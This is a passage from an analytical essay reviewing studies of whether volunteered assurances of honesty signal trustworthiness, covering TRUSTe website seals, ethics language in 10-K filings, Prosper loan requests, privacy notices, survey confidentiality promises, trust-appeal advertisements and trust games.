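None of these studies found that volunteering a promise was a bad sign. On Dutch television it was a very good sign, while in Amsterdam and in the centipede game people kept volunteered promises about as often as requested or compulsory ones. Asking mainly led more people to promise, so listeners could learn less from silence. A buyer who wants to know whether a seller will fit new tyres may therefore learn more by waiting to see whether the seller offers than by asking.

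The result from the Dutch game show does not apply to a seller who says "I would never cheat you" while the buyer is looking at the tyres. Everyone was already wondering whether the Dutch players would share, and the players had time to address it, so a promise needed no explanation and avoiding the subject was itself suspicious. In a showroom, most buyers expect a seller to talk about the car, so a seller who never mentions honesty has avoided nothing. An assurance there can still make the buyer wonder why the seller brought it up, as Grice's maxim of relevance suggests.

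A dislike of lying also does less to deter claims about character. A player who said "I will share" and then grabbed had plainly lied, and the whole audience could see it. "I am honest" can be interpreted in so many ways that a dishonest seller may feel little of the reluctance that kept most grabbers from promising to share.

Suppose, though, that discomfort with lying made dishonest sellers 3.7 times less likely to offer an assurance, as it may have done for contestants on the Dutch show. If 2% of honest sellers volunteer one, and dishonest sellers would be twice as inclined to do so if lying didn't bother them, that discomfort would cut the dishonest sellers' rate from 4% to about 1.1%. An assurance would then be evidence of honesty. But if dishonest sellers were five times as inclined to speak, because they had more to worry about, their rate would fall from 10% to about 2.7%. That is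 still above the honest sellers' 2%, so an assurance would be evidence of dishonesty. The game shows provide little evidence of how much more often dishonest people feel the need to bring up their honesty, because the rules brought it up for everyone.

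## Are those who offer assurances less trustworthy?

On Dutch television, players who volunteered a promise were more likely to share the money, but the rules of the show had already made trust an issue. Websites, companies and borrowers usually choose whether to bring it up. When researchers have compared those that do with those that don't, the ones offering assurances have often been less trustworthy, though an assurance has seldom been a strong sign of this.

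### Seals on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an American organisation that certified how sites handled personal data. The seal was close to a site's own assurance that visitors could trust it, because sites chose whether to apply and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used SiteAdvisor data to compare about half a million of the most visited websites. The company's software gave a new email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware, which secretly monitors what people do on their computers.

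| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman explains the TRUSTe result by adverse selection. This happens when people know more about themselves than the other side does, and an offer attracts the people the other side would rather avoid. For example, people who expect to live a long time are keener to buy annuities, which pay out until the buyer dies. Similarly, the operator of a site that sends spam has good reason to want a seal, and a certifier that hardly checks will grant one.

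A visitor who knew only that a site was popular should have been 97.5% confident that it was sound. About 0.17% of sound sites and 0.38% of unsound ones had a TRUSTe seal, so the likelihood ratio was about 0.45. Seeing the seal should have lowered the visitor's confidence to 94.6%. The risk that the site was unsound had more than doubled, but a visitor who avoided every sealed site would have missed 874 sound sites along with 50 unsound ones.

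The difference between sealed and unsealed sites remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. A more serious worry is that a simple site with no downloads or sign-up form can't install spyware or collect addresses for spam, and also has little use for a privacy seal. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or forms, the estimated effect was about a third smaller but still statistically significant.

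BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's scheme, required more of applicants. A site had to belong to its local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the scheme evaluated applications in detail. Its seal had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, so it should have raised a visitor's trust. But only 3 sites with the seal were bad, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate, and this difference could be due to chance. The article states that the advantage also held among sites with downloads or forms, but its estimate for the seal there is negative, though not significantly so. The contrast with TRUSTe fits the idea that checking matters, but it doesn't prove that BBBOnLine's checks worked.

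TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since the sites it certified paid it fees of up to $7,999 a year. Trustworthy and untrustworthy sites paid on the same terms. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and, according to Edelman, concluded that none required a member to change anything.

If the seal was a bad sign, visitors should eventually have learned to ignore it, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The comparison relies on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4%, probably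 because it includes members outside the most visited sites, so the size of the gap depends on which members one counts.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study. It pointed out that 12% of applicants, on average, failed to earn certification, and that all the others had to change something to get their seal.

This defence is weaker than it sounds. If the 924 sealed sites were the successful 88% of applicants, TRUSTe had turned away about 126 others. If all of those were unsound, then together with the 50 unsound sites that received the seal, 176 of 1,050 applicants were unsound. That is 17%, compared with 2.5% of websites in general. The stricter TRUSTe was, the more strongly its seal must have attracted unsound sites.

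TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor measured the wrong thing. The seal meant that a site disclosed how it used personal data and gave people a choice about it. A site can do that and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe added that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The objection shows that a sealed site could get a bad rating without breaking TRUSTe's rules. It explains the gap between sealed and unsealed sites less well, because a harsh test would raise the failure rate of both. The gap would close only if SiteAdvisor had been wrong about more than half of the 50 sealed sites it rated bad and right about the unsealed ones. Even if TRUSTe had followed its rules perfectly, a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been misled.

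TRUSTe also responded to four sites Edelman had named as examples. It said that two had left the programme, that a third, FunWebProducts, had never had a seal and was on the membership list by mistake, and that the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certification. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months, and that the list also included six sites nearly identical to FunWebProducts. Even if all seven were among the 50 bad sites and none had really had a seal, 43 of 917 sites, or 4.7%, would still be bad.

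### Companies that write about ethics

Companies whose shares trade in the United States file a detailed annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. When a firm calls itself ethical in its 10-K, nobody else vouches for the claim, so it is closer to a bare assurance than a seal is.

Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, looked for ethics-related terms in 10-K annual reports from 1994 to 2006. Firms that used these terms were more likely to be "sin" stocks, such as tobacco and gambling companies. They were also more likely to face class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together, and to score poorly on measures of corporate governance, or how well a company's owners can control its managers. Loughran and colleagues conclude that managers who portray their firms as ethical are more likely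 to be "systematically misleading the public".

That conclusion goes further than the three links support. A cigarette maker that discusses its ethics may be answering its critics without deceiving anyone. Firms in court have even more reason to discuss ethics, because they have to tell shareholders about important lawsuits and will want to say what they have done to put things right.

This alone could produce a strong link with class actions. Suppose 1,000 firms are equally honest and 50 of them happen to face a class action. If 60% of those 50 mention ethics and 20% of the other 950 do, the result is as follows.

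| | Firms | Facing a class action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention ethics | 220 | 30 | 14% |
| Don't mention ethics | 780 | 20 | 3% |

Firms that mention ethics are about five times as likely to be in court, although they are no less honest than other firms. An investor who wants to avoid lawsuits could still treat such mentions as a warning. To learn whether dishonest firms mention ethics more often, a researcher would have to look at reports written before anyone had complained and check which firms later got into trouble. Even then, some managers would already have expected trouble when the reports were written.

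The link with poor governance is harder to explain this way, since a firm can have weak controls without anybody attacking it for them. But weak controls show only that managers could mislead people, not that they have. Also, during the period, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made firms disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, so the law prompted many later mentions of ethics.

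*Can We Trust the Trust Words in 10-Ks* (2024) covers a wider range of outcomes. It finds that firms that use trust words are more likely to receive a letter from the SEC commenting on their filings, pay higher audit fees, and have lower scores for social responsibility. The SEC and the auditors examine a firm's accounts directly, so their concerns are better evidence than a hostile lawsuit. But a large, honest firm with complicated accounts could also attract letters and high fees, and it might use more trust words because it writes more overall, unless the comparison allows for that.

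Loughran and McDonald found a different pattern when they later studied the codes of ethics of 350 large American firms with James Otteson. Firms whose codes used more words about trust and moral behaviour were more likely to receive the Ethisphere Institute's award for the most ethical companies. The award may partly reflect how good a firm's code looks, so it is weak evidence of conduct. Still, the same kind of vocabulary was associated with a good reputation when it appeared in codes of ethics and with lawsuits when it appeared in another type of document.

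### Borrowers who promise to repay

A lender can find out more definitely whether a borrower was reliable. On the American website Prosper, people asked strangers for loans of up to $25,000 and could write whatever they liked to support their request. For *When Words Sweat* (2019), Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein collected 122,479 requests from April 2007 to October 2008. Lenders funded 19,446 of them, and about a third of those borrowers defaulted.

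Netzer and colleagues illustrate their results with two imaginary borrowers who want $2,000 to fix a roof and are financially identical. The first describes a long marriage, two sons and hard work, asks for help, blesses the lender and promises to repay. The second says the roof of a new home is leaking and all household bills are paid on time. Based on the text alone, the first is about eight times as likely to default.

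That can't be attributed to the promise alone, because the first request also contains a plea for help, references to family and a mention of God. The second borrower gives an assurance too, but a lender can check a claim about paying bills against a credit report. The first borrower's promise adds little, since everyone who takes out a loan agrees to repay it.

The word "promise" itself does seem to be a bad sign. *Bless You, Fund Me*, a deBanked article about an earlier version of the study, lists "I promise" among the words that defaulters used more. Niepelt's *Predictors of Default* quotes a list by the writer Seth Stephens-Davidowitz that includes both "promise" and "will pay" among the phrases used by the people least likely to repay.

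In the published study, the word "God" was twice as likely to appear in loan requests from borrowers who defaulted as in requests from those who repaid. Seeing the word should have raised a lender's estimate of the chance of default from about 33% to about 50%, if the lender knew nothing else. The strongest sign of repayment was "reinvest", which was 4.8 times as likely to appear in requests from borrowers who repaid.

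Lenders have other information about borrowers, so the text is useful only if it adds to that. Suppose a computer model is given two loans, one that was repaid and one that ended in default, and has to pick the safer one. Guessing would be right half the time. A model that used financial and demographic data was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for one that used only the text and 72.6% for one that used both. The improvement from adding the text is small, but by a rough calculation, someone who put $1,000 into each of the 1,000 loans that looked most profitable would have earned $57,571 more by taking the text into account.

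This is a surprising amount of information to find in cheap talk. The argument that cheap talk is uninformative assumes that speakers know which words will help them, so they all use the same ones. Borrowers probably didn't know that "reinvest" would look better than "God". If they read the study and changed how they wrote, some of these differences might disappear.

### Dishonest or just poor?

Most of the words associated with default have nothing to do with assurances. Defaulters more often mentioned payday loans, child support, divorce and stress, and they more often asked for help. People who repaid wrote about graduating, getting married and their after-tax income. Someone who mentions a divorce and a payday loan may be accurately explaining why repayment will be difficult.

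Netzer and colleagues also counted words of various types and found that defaulters, somewhat like the liars in earlier studies, referred more to other people and used the present and future tenses more. But a borrower with a sick husband and two children has good reason to write about other people, and anyone asking for a loan has to say something about the future.

Quartz's *The words people use when asking to borrow money* reports that Netzer, discussing preliminary results at a conference, said polite language and the future tense tend to go with promises that people don't intend to keep. The published paper, however, says defaulters may have sincerely expected to repay, and that their writing may reflect doubts about whether they could. Many of these loans also came due during a severe recession.

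The timing of defaults could help distinguish the two explanations. Borrowers who never meant to repay would probably stop paying almost at once, while those who lost a job would stop when their wages stopped. If borrowers who wrote "I promise" mostly defaulted in the first few months, that would suggest dishonesty.

The study is also limited because it could measure default only on funded loans, and lenders turned down 84% of requests. If lenders distrusted people who wrote "God bless you", they would have funded only those who looked safe in other ways, and the study would understate the risk of all such borrowers. If the blessing won lenders over, they would have funded some people they should have refused, and the study would overstate their risk. The second seems more likely for this phrase, because Netzer and colleagues found that "God" and "God bless" were more closely related to default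 than to rejection, which suggests that lenders didn't hold these words against borrowers enough.

### Did calling oneself trustworthy pay?

Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, looked at what Prosper borrowers claimed about themselves rather than at single words. Research assistants read 1,493 loan requests from June 2006 and June 2007 and recorded which of six claims each made. Two years after the loans began, the researchers checked how the 728 funded borrowers were doing.

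| Claim | Requests that made it | Lenders' response | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 62% | More money, lower interest | More often early than merely on time |
| Hardworking | 26% | No clear effect | No clear link |
| In economic hardship | 25% | No clear effect | Worse |
| Successful | 20% | More money, lower interest | No clear link |
| Honest or moral | 15% | No clear effect | Better |
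| Religious | 6% | Perhaps slightly less money | No clear link |

Lenders rewarded borrowers who called themselves trustworthy. These borrowers attracted offers worth 121% of the amount they wanted, on average, compared with 82% for other borrowers. Competition between lenders also cut their interest rates by 7.6% from the maximum they had said they would pay, compared with 4.5% for the others. The advantage remained after Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for credit grades, loan size and personal details, but it was only about a twelfth as large as the advantage of having the best credit grade rather than the worst.

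These borrowers were more likely than others to repay early rather than on time, but their claim did little to predict default. The odds of paying on time rather than defaulting were about twice as high for borrowers who called themselves honest or moral as for other borrowers, yet lenders offered them no more than anyone else.

Making a lot of claims looks like a worse sign. Among funded borrowers, 12% of those who made none of the six claims defaulted, compared with 18% of those who made one, 24% of those who made two, 26% of those who made three and 29% of those who made four or more. But borrowers with poor credit grades, who default more often anyway, made slightly more claims, as one would expect if assurances come from those who need them. The total also includes claims of hardship, which are not really assurances. Once the researchers allowed for credit grades and other details, the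 link between the number of claims and repayment was borderline statistically significant.

### Cheap words, needy senders and weak checks

The three settings are similar in several ways. A sentence in a loan request or an annual report costs nothing, and a TRUSTe seal cost bad sites no more than good ones. Many senders were under pressure from wary visitors, hostile lawyers or poor credit. Hardly anyone checked their claims. TRUSTe largely took applicants at their word, auditors examine a firm's accounts rather than its character, and Prosper verified borrowers' finances but not their stories.

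In these conditions, the senders with the most to gain from an assurance can always give one, and they are often the less reliable ones. The results differ when one of the conditions is missing. Arizona restaurants that agreed to post their hygiene grades were cleaner, on average, than those that didn't, but inspectors assigned the grades. On Dutch television, every player was under the same pressure, and anyone who made a false promise was lying in public.

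The borrowers who called themselves honest are an awkward exception, because they were more likely than others to repay their loans. They needed money, and anyone could make the claim without being checked. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that people who present themselves as moral try to live up to it, which would fit the view that giving one's word makes one more reliable. Or borrowers with something to hide may have preferred to write about their bills or their jobs. Only about 15% of requests included a claim of honesty, so the result probably rests on around a hundred funded loans. But the result matters because "I am an honest person" is closer to what the car dealer says than anything else these researchers measured.

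## Do listeners trust less after an assurance?

The records of websites and borrowers show who offers assurances, but not how listeners react. Experiments that compare an assurance with none have found that trust can fall, rise or stay the same, although few tested a statement as bare as "I am honest".

### Privacy notices

Many companies tell customers how they protect personal data, usually without being asked. A privacy notice legally limits what the company can do, so customers have more reason to be reassured by it than by "I would never cheat you". In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) surveyed managers, and most expected a notice to make customers feel more secure.

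The researchers also ran a field study with Borrowell, a Canadian financial company with more than a million users. Today in Digital's *The Uncomfortable Truth About Privacy Consent Banners*, an interview with Brough, describes the study. To sign up, people had to complete nine steps and give details such as their income, their date of birth and access to a credit report. For seven days, each visitor saw one of two opening screens, chosen at random. One had only a link to the privacy policy, while the other explained the company's commitment to protecting personal information before giving the link. Significantly fewer visitors enrolled after seeing the explanation. Brough estimates that including it could cost Borrowell hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, although this estimate is extrapolated from a single week.

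Brough compares the notice to bulletproof glass in a primary school, which is there to protect people but can make them feel less safe. An interviewee in *Fresh takes on five health data sharing domains* makes the same point with a coffee shop that assures customers its coffee isn't poisoned.

In the online experiments, notices reduced trust and interest in buying even when they emphasised protection. The same happened when the notices left out every data practice that might worry people, so customers weren't just reacting to those practices. The notices didn't change how much customers thought the product was worth. The timing didn't seem to matter either. In an interview also called *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, the researchers told Beck and Sanwal about an unpublished study in which customers reacted similarly whether the notice came before or after the product description.

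The harm disappeared when customers already had a reason to distrust the company. Beck and Sanwal say that notices helped in this case, but the article's abstract says only that they did no harm. Notices may do harm by raising a doubt, which these customers already had. Or these customers may have been so unlikely to buy that their interest could hardly fall.

The harm also disappeared when the notice included what the researchers call benevolence cues, such as "We care about protecting your privacy". In one experiment, customers who saw a notice with such a cue were more interested in buying than customers who saw no notice. This is the most surprising of the results, because the cue has no legal force, any company could say it, and it is the part of the notice that most resembles a car dealer's "I would never cheat you".

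David Norton, one of the researchers, suggests in Fisher College of Business' *Online privacy notices* that the cue shows customers the company is on their side. But customers read the cue as part of a notice, when privacy had already come up, so the result doesn't show what "we care about your privacy" would do by itself. Helpful and harmful wording may also differ only slightly. One of Brough's examples of a benevolence cue is a statement that the company is committed to protecting the customer's information, and the explanation that put off Borrowell's visitors was about the same kind of commitment.

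Saying nothing can also put buyers off. In the last experiment, a conspicuous lack of privacy information reduced interest in buying, much as its presence did. Apple's App Store, for example, gives each app a privacy label, which can state that the developer has provided no details, so shoppers who read it learn that the information is missing. Most shoppers don't notice when an ordinary website has no privacy notice.

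Customers who distrust a company because of its privacy notice can end up with less protection. Brough and colleagues found that people were often more willing to buy from a company with no privacy notice, which had promised nothing, than from one that had accepted legal limits. Buyers can also make the opposite mistake and trust dishonest sellers who vouch for themselves.

According to the literature review in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, some studies found that including a privacy policy on a website increased trust, but trust can fall when the policy looks like a formal, legalistic agreement. That fits the benevolence result, since warm words make a notice seem less like a contract.

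### Promises of confidentiality

Survey researchers need strangers to answer personal questions, so they promise to keep the answers confidential. They have been testing whether this promise helps since the 1970s.

Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990), in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, reported three experiments from West Germany. In one, in March 1988, a researcher approached 159 students in the University of Mannheim canteen with a letter about an upcoming survey. Some letters didn't mention confidentiality, some promised anonymity in a single sentence, and the rest discussed it at length, cited the data protection law and came with a leaflet. The stronger the assurance, the fewer students agreed to fill in a one-page questionnaire on the spot or to sign up for the full survey.

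To find out why, the researchers showed the same three kinds of letter to another 48 students and asked what they expected the survey to be like. Students who received the leaflet expected more questions that were very personal or that they would rather not answer. They also thought their answers were more likely to fall into the wrong hands, despite the leaflet's promise to prevent this. The single sentence did not have these effects.

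Hippler and colleagues explain this roughly as Grice would. Students assume that a researcher who dwells on confidentiality has a reason to, and the obvious reason is that the questions are more sensitive than the title suggests.

In the third experiment, the researchers wrote to 198 adults chosen at random from the register of residents in the town of Viernheim. Half of them received the detailed assurance and the leaflet. The table leaves out people who had moved or died and those the researchers couldn't reach by phone.

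| | No assurance | Detailed assurance and leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 62 | 63 |
| Agreed to take part | 26 (42%) | 14 (22%) |
| Returned the questionnaire | 16 (26%) | 12 (19%) |

The assurance nearly halved the number of people who agreed, and this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of those who agreed despite the leaflet went on to return the questionnaire, so the gap had narrowed by the end. Hippler and colleagues call the final difference marginally significant, but a standard test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.36, which is too high to support that description. The leaflet may have put off only people who wouldn't have finished anyway. The researchers also suggest that it may have made the survey seem more important, or that people were pleasantly surprised to find so few awkward questions.

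Someone who believes the promise of confidentiality may still refuse a survey because they don't want to spend half an hour on embarrassing questions. The reasons people gave for refusing are consistent with this. Only about a fifth mentioned data protection, and they did so no more often after the leaflet. But the students' fear that their answers would go astray suggests that the leaflet also lowered trust.

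### When people already expect sensitive questions

If people treat an assurance as a clue to what a survey is about, the assurance should affect them less when they already know the topic. Suppose one survey in five asks sensitive questions, and researchers enclose an assurance leaflet with 80% of those surveys and 20% of the others. The table shows the probability a careful reader should assign to sensitive questions.

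| | Before seeing the leaflet | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The title gives nothing away | 20% | 50% |
| The title makes sensitive questions almost certain | 95% | 99% |
| The title gives nothing away, but every survey must include a leaflet | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, readers learn something unwelcome about the questions from the leaflet, and its promise of confidentiality has to offset that. In the second, they learn almost nothing new about the questions, so the promise can help.

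Hippler and colleagues expected this but had tested only harmless topics. They cite some support from Singer's earlier research in the United States, in which interviewers gave people different assurances. The assurances did not significantly change how many people took part, but people who were promised complete confidentiality skipped fewer of the sensitive questions and admitted to more.

Singer, von Thurn and Miller later pooled the experiments on the subject in *Confidentiality assurances and response*. They found no evidence that stronger assurances generally improve response. Assurances did improve response when the questions were sensitive, by a small but statistically significant amount, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies. This result comes from comparing different surveys, not from an experiment that paired the same assurance with both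 sensitive and non-sensitive questions. The review also doesn't show that assurances are harmless in surveys without sensitive questions, only that they don't reliably help there.

Researchers have not repeated the German results in later web surveys, but they haven't really tried to. For *Undisclosed privacy. The effect of privacy rights design on response rates* (2014), Van der Haer and Meidert invited 2,623 first-year students at the University of Konstanz to a survey about their studies. Half received an email that explained their privacy rights in detail, and half received a short version. About 40% of those who got the short email started the survey, compared with 39% of those who got the long one. The researchers also put the explanation on the welcome screen in bold type for some students, and required some to tick a box saying they had read and accepted it. Neither change made a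 significant difference by itself.

Students who had received the long email abandoned the survey more often if they also had to tick the box (24%, compared with 19% without it). After the short email, students abandoned it less often if they had to tick the box (14%, compared with 24%). Van der Haer and Meidert think the long email and the box together asked too much of people. That explains the first difference but not the second, and with several combinations to compare, one could easily look striking by chance.

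Every student in this study received an assurance, because German law required one. The experiment therefore shows that emphasising a routine assurance does little, but it can't show whether giving one has an effect. The law may partly explain this result, since people learn nothing about the questions from a statement that every survey has to include (see the last row of the table). In 1990 Hippler and colleagues warned against German proposals to make such assurances compulsory, arguing that they scare people off. But people who know that the law requires the leaflet have no reason to ask why this researcher enclosed it.

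Brough and colleagues told Beck and Sanwal that customers will probably pay less attention to privacy notices as the notices become more common, while a missing notice will stand out more.

### A garage that asks for trust

The clearest evidence that an assurance can raise trust comes from advertising. In a 1999 doctoral dissertation, *You can trust me*, Li reported two experiments on advertisements that asked people to trust a brand. Compared with similar advertisements without the appeal, these made people rate the brand as more trustworthy, like it more and feel more inclined to try it.

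*Trust me I'm an advert!* (Mortimer and Danbury, 2012) describes the version of the study that Li published with Miniard in 2006. People saw an advertisement for an invented car-repair company, which sometimes included the words "You can trust us to do the job for you". With those words, people thought more favourably of the advertisement and the company, considered the company more trustworthy, and were more willing to use it.

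This is close to the dealer's "I would never cheat you", but its effect was the opposite of the one expected from folklore. The setting may explain why. Many drivers can't tell whether a mechanic has done the work properly or charged for an unnecessary part, so they probably already wonder whether they can trust a garage. They also expect advertisements to be favourable, so they needn't ask why this one is. The sentence is also a little more specific than "we are honest", because it refers to a job the customer wants done.

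The company's lack of a reputation may also have helped, as it did for unknown sellers in the earlier market with credulous and wary buyers. The experiment shows that the assurance can work on strangers, but not that it would help a garage whose customers already think well of it.

Asking people how trustworthy a company is makes all of them think about trust, including those whose advertisement never mentioned it, which could hide any harm done by raising the subject. People who have just read "You can trust us" also have an answer ready when they are asked. They might not give the same answer a week later, when choosing a garage to fix a broken clutch.

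People sound much harder to persuade when researchers ask them directly what makes them trust an advertisement. Mortimer and Danbury showed nine newspaper advertisements to 38 marketing students in focus groups. The students were suspicious of the word "free", small print and prices that began with "from", and they preferred simple, clear advertisements. Their main reason for trusting a brand was that they or their families had used it. One student said, "I only trust ads for trustworthy brands." But the research on lie detection found that people are poor judges of what sways them, and these students never compared the same advertisement with and without an assurance.

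### Do reasons make an assurance work?

Another experiment found that a claim without support had no effect on trust. Kim and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Trust-Assuring Arguments on Consumer Trust in Internet Stores*, used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument to divide assurances into parts. The claim is what the store wants customers to believe, the data are the grounds for it, and the backing is a reason to accept the data. For instance, a store might claim that its delivery is reliable, give as data that it uses well-known shipping companies, and name them as backing.

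In a laboratory experiment, 112 people saw an online store with no assurances, with claims only, with claims and data, or with all three parts.

| What the store provided | Trust compared with no assurance |
|---|---|
| Claim only | No significant increase |
| Claim and data | Higher |
| Claim, data and backing | Highest |

The cheap-talk view predicts the result for bare claims. Naming the courier gives customers something they can check, which makes the assurance more like a disclosure.

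Kim and Benbasat's result conflicts with Li's, though perhaps not by much. If Kim and Benbasat divided people equally, each group had only 28, too few to detect anything but a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a modest rise in trust from a bare claim. Li also found that appeals with reasons for trust worked better than simple ones, and that explicitly asking for trust made no difference to the reasoned appeals. The two sets of experiments therefore agree that giving reasons helps.

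But giving reasons didn't help the German leaflet, which explained the legal safeguards at length and did more harm than a single sentence. Borrowell also lost customers when it used a longer explanation instead of the link alone. Reasons seem to help when listeners already want to know whether to trust the speaker, but otherwise a long list of them may only make the subject seem more serious. This interpretation comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same reasons to people who were already worried and people who weren't.

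### When the speaker profits from trust

Companies such as Airbnb and Uber depend on trust between users who are strangers, and take a share of what those users spend. In *Fostering trust*, Cicognani, Romagnoli and Soraperra (2024) tested whether it matters that a company that talks about trust also makes money from it.

The researchers recruited 1,238 people online for a trust game. A sender had 100 points and could pass any number of them to a receiver. The points passed were tripled, and the receiver could return as many as they liked. A third player represented the company and, in some conditions, could send both of them a ready-made message. It advised the sender to pass on everything and the receiver to return half. One version said this would earn them more money, and the other said it would show the sender's trust and the receiver's gratitude. The third player kept a tenth of the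 tripled points in the for-profit condition and earned a fixed amount in the non-profit condition. All the players knew which condition applied.

| | No message possible | Message about money | Message about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit: average points passed | 44 | 66 | 56 |
| For-profit: senders who passed anything | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| Non-profit: average points passed | 51 | 59 | 56 |
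| Non-profit: senders who passed anything | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Cicognani and colleagues conclude that talk of trust can backfire when it comes from a company that profits from it, but this is true only in comparison with talk of money. On average, senders passed on significantly more points after the message about trust than when no message was possible. That increase may not have been due to the talk of trust, because both messages also told senders what to do, and some may simply have followed the advice.

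The evidence of harm is that, in the for-profit condition, 24% of senders passed on nothing after the message about trust, compared with 12% after the message about money, a statistically significant difference. Senders who did pass something on gave about the same amount after either message, so the message about trust seems to have deterred a minority from giving anything, without affecting the rest. When no message was possible, 16% passed on nothing, and the difference between that and 24% could be due to chance.

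It is also uncertain whether the company's profits affected the result. The gap between the two messages was about 10 points in the for-profit condition and 3 in the non-profit one. The difference between those gaps, about 7 points, had a standard error of nearly 8, so profit may have been irrelevant. The researchers also ran the sessions over a year and assigned people to messages according to the session they joined, so the assignment wasn't strictly random.

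In a follow-up, 403 other people read about the for-profit game and judged one of the messages. They rated the message about trust somewhat less honest and accurate than the one about money. However, they didn't expect receivers to return less after it, or think senders had held back to deny the company its profit. It is therefore unclear how doubting the message would lead senders to refuse to trust the receiver, who hadn't written it.

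On average, senders who refused didn't lose points by refusing. A sender in the for-profit game needed the receiver to return 37% of the points to break even, but receivers who had read the message about trust returned about 33%.

*Why So Skeptical?* reports an online experiment with 757 people that deals more directly with listeners who suspect a motive. Consumers who were sceptical of a website's seal were more likely to infer that the site was trying to manipulate them, distrusted the site more and felt less protected. This fits the view that an assurance shows a wish to persuade, and Edelman's data on sealed sites suggest that such scepticism was sometimes reasonable. But these are effects of scepticism, not of the seal, so a seal could still reassure enough other visitors to be worth displaying.

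### What separates the results

The table compares the experiments on three points that might explain why their results differ. Brough and colleagues tested the effect of an existing reason for distrust. The other entries about what people had in mind are inferred from the setting.

| Assurance | Was the risk already in mind? | Speaker | Reasons given? | Result compared with no assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
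| Privacy notice | Mostly not | Companies selling online | Yes | Lower trust |
| Privacy notice, customer already distrustful | Yes | Companies selling online | Yes | No fall |
| Privacy notice with "we care" | Mostly not | Companies selling online | Yes | No fall, and a rise in one experiment |
| Confidentiality leaflet, harmless topic | Mostly not | Research institute | Yes | Fewer people agreed |
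| Confidentiality promise, sensitive questions | Yes | Various | Varied | Slightly better response |
| "You can trust us to do the job for you" | Probably | Invented garage | No | Higher trust |
| Store's claim only | Probably | Online store | No | No clear change |
| Store's claim with data or backing | Probably | Online store | Yes | Higher trust |
| Message about trust | Probably | For-profit intermediary | No | More points passed, but the message also gave advice |

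The results correspond most closely to whether people were already thinking about the risk. Assurances did harm mainly when the subject hadn't come up, and did no harm or some good when it probably had. We would expect this pattern if assurances bring to mind a doubt that people didn't already have.

*Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) provides some indirect support. The researchers asked people online whether they had done various embarrassing or illegal things, and varied how professional the website looked. People admitted to more on an unprofessional-looking site, even though a separate group judged it the riskier place to disclose such information. The effect largely disappeared when people were first made to think about privacy. The researchers also left out consent forms, because they worried that a form would make everyone think about privacy. They tested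 a site's appearance rather than an assurance, but the result suggests that small cues matter most to people who haven't yet thought about the danger.

Two results don't fit. Borrowell's visitors were about to hand over their income and credit report, so many of them must have thought about privacy, yet the explanation still put some off. Participants also trusted the well-reviewed television seller less, even though they already had reason to suspect the website. His bragging may have caused that loss of trust.

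The speaker's reputation has a less consistent effect. Boasting hurt well-regarded sellers more than badly regarded ones, and privacy notices did not harm companies that customers already distrusted. In both cases, the more trusted speaker had more to lose. But a flat denial of vaccine risks was less effective than a mild one only when it came from a drug company, the less trusted source. These results may fit together if the effect depends on both how much trust a speaker starts with and how suspect the speaker's motives seem. A respected garage has a lot of trust to lose, while a drug company gives people more reason to look for a hidden purpose. No experiment has varied both factors with the same assurance, so this explanation is tentative.

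The evidence on giving reasons for an assurance is firmer in one respect, because Li's study and Kim and Benbasat's study each compared assurances with and without reasons within a single experiment. This evidence applies to garages and shops that were trying to win customers and doesn't extend to leaflets about dangers nobody had thought of.

If this pattern holds for cars, a dealer's "I would never cheat you" may do less harm than people think. Most buyers already wonder whether the dealer will cheat them, so the assurance doesn't introduce the suspicion, and buyers who know nothing about the dealer may even find it mildly reassuring. It is riskier for a neighbour selling a car to a friend.
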